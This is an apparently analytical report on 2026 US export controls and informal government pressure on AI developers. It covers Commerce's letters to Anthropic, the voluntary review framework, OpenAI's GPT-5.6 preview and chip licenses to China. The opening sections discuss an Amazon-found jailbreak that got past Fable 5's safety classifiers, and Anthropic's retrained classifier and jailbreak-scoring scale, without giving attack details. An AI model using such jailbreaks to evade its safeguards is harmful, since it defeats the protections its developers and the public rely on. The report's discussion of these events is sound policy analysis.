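The evidence on how serious the jailbreak was is better, and it mostly favors Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The letter is weaker evidence than Moussouris's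 account, since she appears to have been the only outside expert who had seen the report. Anthropic then ran its own tests, in which several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic chose what to show Moussouris and ran the tests itself, so neither source is fully independent. But anyone with access to the report and the models could check the test results, and no official has published contrary ones.

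Officials did have an argument that still holds: if a guardrail gives way to a harmless request, it might also give way to a dangerous one. thezvi compared this to a bear that leaves its cage and eats only two flowers, where the problem is the open cage. He doubted that the worry applied here, and proposed testing whether the Amazon technique let Fable 5 exploit real software flaws that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. No one has published such a test. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only harmless work that the company had blocked as a safety margin, and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic's account.

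The last dispute concerns China and bears on the letter's legal basis. Tom's Hardware repeated a Semafor report that the White House had acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Earlier, Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a Glasswing list that officials had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing the Washington Post. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. News accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report may have been more the occasion for the letter than the reason for it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told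 a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI did the assessment work, but he did not provide the assessment.

### The text of the letter

Reuters had seen a copy of the letter by 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," Lutnick wrote, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered exporting the models from the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic could apply through BIS's ordinary online portal, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls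 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

The published letter confirmed Anthropic's complaint that it contained no specifics. Lutnick asserted an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, as Freifeld reported, but he gave no supporting facts and did not mention the jailbreak that officials were discussing with reporters. Publication also settled which legal authority Commerce was using. Just Security had supposed on 15 June that it was the authority over weapons of mass destruction, but the letter relied on two other provisions.

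The first is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). It resembles the provision behind the chip letters, but it addresses the risk of use by the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but offered no precedent for a license requirement that covered every foreign person in the world on that ground. Commerce could answer that access to a model is easy to pass on, so an account opened in Paris might end up serving an agency in Beijing. That would explain a broad control, but it is a weak reason for shutting out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test the safeguards. Lutnick did not give this reason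 or any other.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. That may be a good answer for section 744.22(b), but it is less obviously one for section 4817, under which Commerce controls a technology rather than merely warning an exporter about a customer.

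### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Both provisions depend on there being an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took the government's position seriously in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written on 15 June, before the text was public. He separated three things that Commerce might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

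The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein considered them most clearly suited to export control because they are the technology itself. BIS had put the weights of some advanced models on its control list in the now unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. But Anthropic's users never receive the weights, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, possibly including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

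The argument that the models' outputs are exports is stronger, because Commerce would not have to show that using a model is itself an export. The regulations treat information as "technology" if it is necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that told a user how to build such a tool could therefore be controlled technology, and Anthropic would release it by sending the answer. But nearly all of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with cyberattacks, so a ban on every answer to every foreigner could be justified only as a precaution, if the classifiers could not be trusted to block the dangerous ones. The legal case then depends on the same unpublished evidence as the dispute over the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objected that the letter targeted the models themselves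 and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone make.

That leaves access, which is what Anthropic had to shut off. BIS's own record makes it hard to treat access as an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS jurisdiction over remote access. This suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked it, although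 a vote in one chamber is weaker evidence than the agency's own opinions.

Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. With enough access, a rival could extract much of what the weights contain. Anthropic is poorly placed to dismiss this, since it has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek and others of doing it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work back from object code, the form that a computer runs, to the source code that people write, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a chat with a model should not count as a release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the model from its answers.

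The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for software that a company has widely disseminated. That is hard to reconcile with another argument against the letter, that users never receive the software, though lawyers often present inconsistent arguments as alternatives.

The critics have the stronger case on access. BIS is allowed to change how it reads its regulations, but it did so in a letter to one company and left its old opinions online for everyone else. A cloud company reading those opinions on 13 June would have concluded that it could serve foreign customers freely. Mayer Brown's lawyers warned that, on a broad reading, any company selling AI over the cloud might now need licenses. On a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with the offensive abilities of these two models. An administration official told Axios something close to the narrower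 reading, saying that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. Companies therefore learned of a rule for the whole industry from an anonymous official in a news story.

No court tested these arguments while the controls lasted. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic itself negotiated. thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win on the law, but that suing would end any chance of a political settlement.

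### The letter of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder and its chief compute officer, took a leading part, and Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick's second letter, addressed to Brown and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the license requirement for providing Mythos 5 to entities listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and a determination that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

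The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for approved users, while the one with more safeguards stayed offline. That order makes sense if the worry was who might use the models, but it fits less well with the public explanation, which was a hole in Fable 5's guardrails.

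As written, the first letter concerned only foreign persons, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. After the second letter, an American organization could in practice get Mythos 5 back only if Commerce had put it on the list. Wingrove and Metz could not determine what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On the same day, at officials' request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

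### The withdrawal and its conditions

On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". In the post, which Miller quoted, he credited a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. This was a rare case of the government itself publicly ending a restriction it had imposed by private letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

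The conditions were in a third letter, also private and addressed to Brown. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic: to proactively detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

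The letter does not specify which risks Anthropic must detect, how quickly it must report malicious activity, or whether working on protocols means waiting for the government's agreement before a release. It gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce decides that Anthropic has broken its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers also pointed out that the commitments bind one company and leave other developers without a standard.

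Anthropic published a fuller account of its side. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It promised designated officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards. It also said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. But it described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It is not public whether Commerce regards those details as the commitments in Lutnick's letter, and Commerce could reimpose the controls based on its own understanding of them.

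Anthropic also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. But the scale does not bind Commerce, which could treat each new jailbreak as a change of circumstances, and Anthropic still expects people to find more. In July Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

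## When does a voluntary request to an AI company work as a rule?

When Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that BIS had tools to limit the spread of AI models, he had in mind developers who might ignore a process that President Trump had set up as voluntary. Trump created it in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order is public and appears in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

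### The order of 2 June

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process had to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

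Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A company that followed every step would therefore go through a government phase, then a partner phase of no stated length, before releasing the model to everyone. An earlier draft, which Gizmodo obtained after Trump abruptly decided not to sign it in May, had allowed the government up to 90 days.

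The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. The disclaimer limits only section 3. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so Commerce did not contradict the order when it imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under export control law. A further clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. If officials treated the framework as a licensing system anyway, a developer could cite the disclaimer but could not sue to enforce it.

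A company can decline to hand over its model early, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same objection about being labeled a covered frontier model. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, so the practical worry is how other agencies might use it. Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that Trump had given the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the week that Anthropic released Fable 5, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a directive restricting CAISI, Commerce's testing body.

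### A framework that companies could read but not copy

An administration official announced on 3 August that the framework had been finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to see. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

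Nearly everything else known about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke anonymously. The next day White House staff briefed invited companies on the text, and Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described the contents. The framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either quality. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with access limited to some employees, and officials would keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

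The framework did not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and under its text it could not be read as restricting them after release. This should have reassured open-source developers, but most had no official way to learn it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left these developers out of the preview.

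Attending the August meeting did not help the companies much. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), they had marked up the draft, but the White House would not let them scan or photograph the final document at the meeting, so they were working partly from memory. A month later, people involved still did not know how to start the process or which officials would review a model, and one paraphrased the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

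A voluntary scheme ought to let a company weigh the terms before deciding whether to take part, but companies that were not briefed on this framework could not do so. Semafor reported concern within the industry that these companies might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. The officials who refused to publish the framework told companies that they planned a public event to promote it.

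Critics on the left and right wanted the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that early access to models gives the government power to deny them to the public, and that sharing the terms only with the largest companies invites regulatory capture. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation usually wants stricter AI rules and Thierer usually wants fewer, so their agreement makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

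The White House did not give Semafor a reason for keeping the framework secret. A description of how the government stores and inspects unreleased models would be useful to a spy, which is a reason to withhold the security annexes but not the definition of who is covered. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much influence industry had had on the text. A week later the framework was still unpublished, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not establish, among other things, whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

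### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready before the framework existed. On 25 June, 23 days into the 60 that Trump had allowed, Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* that the company would hold back the model's general release. OpenAI confirmed the leaks on 26 June.

OpenAI announced that it was releasing three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as a limited preview at the government's request, pending a framework for evaluating advanced AI. It expected a wider release within weeks and opposed making government previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, put the number of partners in the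 preview at about 20.

The best-known detail is a leaked remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information reported the remark, and McNeal (2026) repeated it in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared its partners' names with the government. That would be notification, whereas approving each customer would amount to licensing. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, described the partners as vetted by the federal government, which fits Altman's version better. It may rest on the same leak, however, and nobody has published the list, the criteria or the request.

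*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release after a preview of less than two weeks. Commerce was an odd department to give clearance, because under the June order the NSA director decides which models are covered, and Commerce has only a consulting role, through its standards institute. Commerce does, however, have the power to send is-informed letters.

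The administration can reasonably defend how it handled GPT-5.6. Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone after its release, while OpenAI never had to withdraw anything. About 20 organizations could use GPT-5.6 from the start, and everyone else waited about twelve days. The government was still designing its tests, and a company's agreement to a short staged release gives officials time without a legal order that might be hard to undo. OpenAI was also free to discuss the request, and did.

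Critics saw a pattern in the two cases. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval regime. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that companies now faced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks and so not hiring the experts they needed. Five Democratic senators were more moderate in an August letter, released by the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026), and accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns. But they objected that even justified interventions do wider harm when the standards behind them are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", as CyberScoop quoted the letter.

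### Where persuasion becomes coercion

US lawyers call informal government pressure on a private party jawboning. Officials can criticize a company, warn it and ask it to change course, and some legal scholars defend agency threats as a sensible way to govern a fast-changing industry. But the First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech by coercing a third party, just as it bars direct censorship.

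The leading early case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1963. Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it wrote to distributors listing titles it disliked, thanking them in advance for cooperating and reminding them that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The state argued that the letters were only advice, and ignoring one broke no law. The Court still found a system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly disregard an official's veiled threat to have them prosecuted.

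Later courts had to decide how much power an official needs before a request counts as a threat. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a Chicago-area sheriff wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for a website that carried adult advertisements, and both companies dropped it within days. A federal appeals court ruled against the sheriff even though he did not regulate credit card companies. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), another appeals court found no coercion in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren urging Amazon to change how it promoted a book about COVID-19, partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon for refusing.

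The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 and indicated that she would be less interested in pursuing violations of state insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to reconsider their links to the NRA. Lloyd's agreed to cut its ties.

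The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could proceed with its lawsuit. They held that a plaintiff states a claim by plausibly alleging conduct that, viewed in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. They examined four factors that lower courts had been using: the official's word choice and tone, whether the official had regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. None of these is decisive, and a threat need not be explicit. The Court gave particular weight to authority, reasoning that people feel less free to ignore an official who has direct power over them.

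### The test applied to GPT-5.6

The wording appears to favor the government, since by every account officials made a request and no explicit threat has come to light. But the commission in *Bantam Books* also used polite language, and the exact words of the request to OpenAI are not public.

Commerce's authority, by contrast, is strong evidence that the request worked as a rule. Commerce could send OpenAI an is-informed letter, and however doubtful its legal basis, the company would have to comply before contesting it, as Anthropic had to. Vullo's leverage over Lloyd's depended on violations that she could prosecute through normal channels, whereas Commerce needed only to find an unacceptable risk.

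The evidence on how OpenAI understood the request is mixed. Altman's reported remark suggests he believed the government was in control, and OpenAI publicly opposed making the practice permanent, which would be unusual if it had freely chosen the arrangement. But a company may have its own reasons to stage the release of a powerful model. Anthropic, for example, had held back its Mythos models for months without being ordered to.

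The last factor, reference to adverse consequences, depends heavily on context. On the day of the preview, the letter to Anthropic was two weeks old and Fable 5 was still offline, so officials did not need to mention this to OpenAI. Kessler's July testimony is the closest to an official statement of the link, but he gave it after OpenAI had complied.

On these facts, a court would probably find coercion plausible enough to let a lawsuit go ahead, mainly because of the Anthropic letter. If Commerce had never sent that letter, the same request would have looked much more like persuasion. A voluntary request is therefore hard to judge by its text alone, even if the government published it.

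A claim under *Vullo* must involve speech as well as coercion, and it is unsettled whether releasing a hosted AI model is speech. Even if it is, officials would say they were worried about hacking, not about what GPT-5.6 might say, whereas the New York regulator in *Vullo* allegedly wanted to weaken the NRA's advocacy. A court that accepted the security motive might well treat the request as a regulation of dangerous conduct, which the government can justify much more easily. So the pressure may have been coercive in the ordinary sense without violating the First Amendment.

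Remedies are also hard to obtain. OpenAI did not sue, and Commerce cleared the model before a judge could have considered a case. Customers shut out of the preview would have difficulty suing because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over officials' pressure on social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government, rather than the companies' own judgment, had caused the removals. A ChatGPT user could show causation somewhat more easily, because OpenAI cited the government's request as its reason. Damages are unlikely either way. After the *Vullo* case returned to the lower court, that court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, and the Supreme Court has almost entirely ruled out First Amendment damages claims against federal officials.

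So a request can work as a rule in many cases where no court would treat it as one. Parrillo's findings about guidance apply closely, since a developer has to deal with the same officials at every release and a long delay would put it behind rivals that release new models every few weeks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. That is right about the largest developers of closed models. It is less clearly right about small developers, which may never hear from the government, and it is wrong about open models if the leaked text is accurate.

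### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September the administration tried a more public form of agreement. After a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed commitments known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

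On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the task force's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called the accord nonbinding. Reuters reported two of the deadlines. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

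The accord is legally weaker than the request to OpenAI, because nobody has tied it to a release that Commerce could hold up, but it may work better as a rule. Reporters and competitors know who signed, what the signers promised and when each promise falls due, so they can tell when a company misses a date. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry one out also runs some risk of action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a false public promise as deceptive. The August framework has neither safeguard. The accord is weakest after the deadlines pass, because outside auditors work for the companies that hire them, and the public will learn what they find only if someone decides to publish it.

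### The request to pause cryptography research

The next known request was also private. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and private messages, and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses that their models had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

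On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The public has only a newspaper's account of the request and the companies' account of their own precautions. Neither the wording of the NSA's request nor the weaknesses are public. Secrecy about the weaknesses is easy to defend, because publishing an attack before anyone has replaced the vulnerable system would help criminals first.

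A secret request to stop the research is harder to defend. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A mathematical result is also closer to ordinary speech than a hosted model is, so the First Amendment objection to coercion would be stronger here than in the GPT-5.6 case. The NSA does not license civilian research, but under the June order its director decides which AI models are covered, and both companies will want to release more models.

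The NSA has made a request of this kind before, and more openly. Around 1980, university researchers had begun publishing cryptography that the agency would have preferred to keep quiet, and its director asked for a way to review papers in advance. In 1981, a group of academics and NSA representatives recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send manuscripts to the agency before publication. The group published its report, along with a dissent by one member, the computer scientist George Davida, so any researcher could read the terms and decide whether to take part. In the present case, readers of the joint statement cannot tell whether the companies restricted access on their own initiative or because the agency asked them to.

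## What was undisclosed in the licenses for AI chips sold to China?

An export license legally binds the company that holds it, unlike the White House's voluntary requests to AI developers, and Congress has made license files secret by law. Starting in August 2025, BIS used licenses to reopen the Chinese market to Nvidia and AMD. The public learned the terms in pieces, from a presidential press conference, securities filings, leaks and finally, in November 2026, a congressional committee.

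### Why license files are secret

ECRA, the statute behind these controls, lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to licenses. Its *Enforcement* section, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), makes licensing records confidential. The provision covers license applications, licenses, licensing decisions and "information pertaining thereto", as well as advisory opinions and evidence from investigations. The Commerce Secretary may release this material only after determining that release is in the national interest. A freedom-of-information request for a chip license will therefore normally fail, even if the requester knows exactly what to ask for.

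Besides guarding trade secrets, confidentiality encourages exporters to be candid with BIS. That is a good reason to protect what a company submits and a weaker reason to protect conditions that officials wrote, but the statute treats both alike. License holders sometimes disclose terms themselves, as Nvidia has done with some of its terms to investors, but they choose what to mention with their shareholders in mind.

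Congress has required Commerce to hand over any license file that the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests. The committee and its members may not disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrats on the two committees that oversee export controls, read the first license for Nvidia's H200 chip and warned that it endangered national security. The disclosure limits prevented them from explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). The public therefore could not check the warning, which came from two opponents of the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have answered them by releasing the license.

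### The 15 percent share of H20 sales

The BIS letter of April 2025 stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20, its chip for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). In July the administration said it would allow sales again as part of a deal with Beijing. On 11 August President Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent of the revenue and settled for 15, "because I'm giving you a release". An unnamed official said AMD would pay the same share on its MI308 chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

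Some BIS lawyers and other career staff learned of the arrangement from the news. One BIS official told the newsletter that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. This is consistent with a filing, quoted by Capital Brief, in which Nvidia said that the government had granted H20 licenses in August and that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

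The payment was probably not a secret license condition. If the BIS official was right, even someone with the whole license file would not have found it. Nobody outside the talks could tell when the money was due, which revenue counted or what would happen if Nvidia did not pay. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia warned shareholders that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that faced no such demand. Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licenses, and 15 percent of that would be only about $9 million.

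### The 25 percent charge on H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, but it is more powerful than the H20.

The administration put much more of this bargain in writing in January 2026, when BIS published a rule in the *Federal Register* that moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), an applicant had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to US customers, that the Chinese buyer had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

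Within days, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, was citing this text to argue that a shortage of memory chips should limit the number of licenses, as Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported. Outsiders could not have made a comparable argument about the H20 licenses.

The testing condition also gave the government a way to collect its money. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so chips sold directly to China would not pass through the United States. The chips had to go there for inspection, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff, due on arrival, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Nvidia then re-exported the chips to China under its license.

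BIS did not publish the buyers' names, the quantities or other license terms. Lawmakers had asked in December for details of each license within 48 hours of approval, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. In a May letter, Senator Chris Coons was still asking Lutnick how many H200s BIS had licensed and how many had shipped, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported. Nine days later, three people briefed on the licenses told Reuters that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that the licenses limited each customer to 75,000 H200s.

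| | H20, August 2025 | H200, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government made public | Trump's remarks on the 15 percent share | Licensing criteria and a 25 percent tariff |
| Legal form of the payment | None published | Import tariff |
| What companies or leaks revealed | The "expectation" of payment; its absence from the licenses | About ten buyers; a limit of 75,000 chips each |
| What remained undisclosed in May 2026 | Buyers, quantities, license conditions, method of payment | Most quantities and the full license conditions |

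### Why the administration allowed the sales

Officials argued that the chips were old. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent under another name. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January rule by saying that export controls should evolve with technology while still protecting national security. Lutnick had argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia, which has billions at stake, agrees. On this view, if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones, and the United States will lose both the income and the influence.

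Critics answered that an older chip can still be dangerous. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren and Senator Andy Kim pointed out that the Justice Department had just charged people with trying to smuggle the same H200 chips to China. They also objected that the public could not see how Commerce made such decisions.

None of the officials' arguments explains the payment. The government has little reason to license harmless chips, and a tariff does not make dangerous chips safer. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the China committee, made this point about the H20. The best reply is that permission to sell in China is worth a great deal to Nvidia, and taxpayers might as well get part of the value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the H20 arrangement as a possible model for other companies. But Peter Harrell, a White House official under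 Biden, warned that agencies might then grant unsafe licenses because they wanted the money.

### License fee, export tax or voluntary payment

ECRA forbids the government to charge for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing under Biden, reads this as a ban on any fee connected with a license. The provision could also be read more narrowly, as banning only charges for handling paperwork and not a share of later sales. That reading is harder to defend because Trump said Nvidia was paying for the release. Kendler thought the legal authority for the payments was murky even if they were side deals outside the licensing process.

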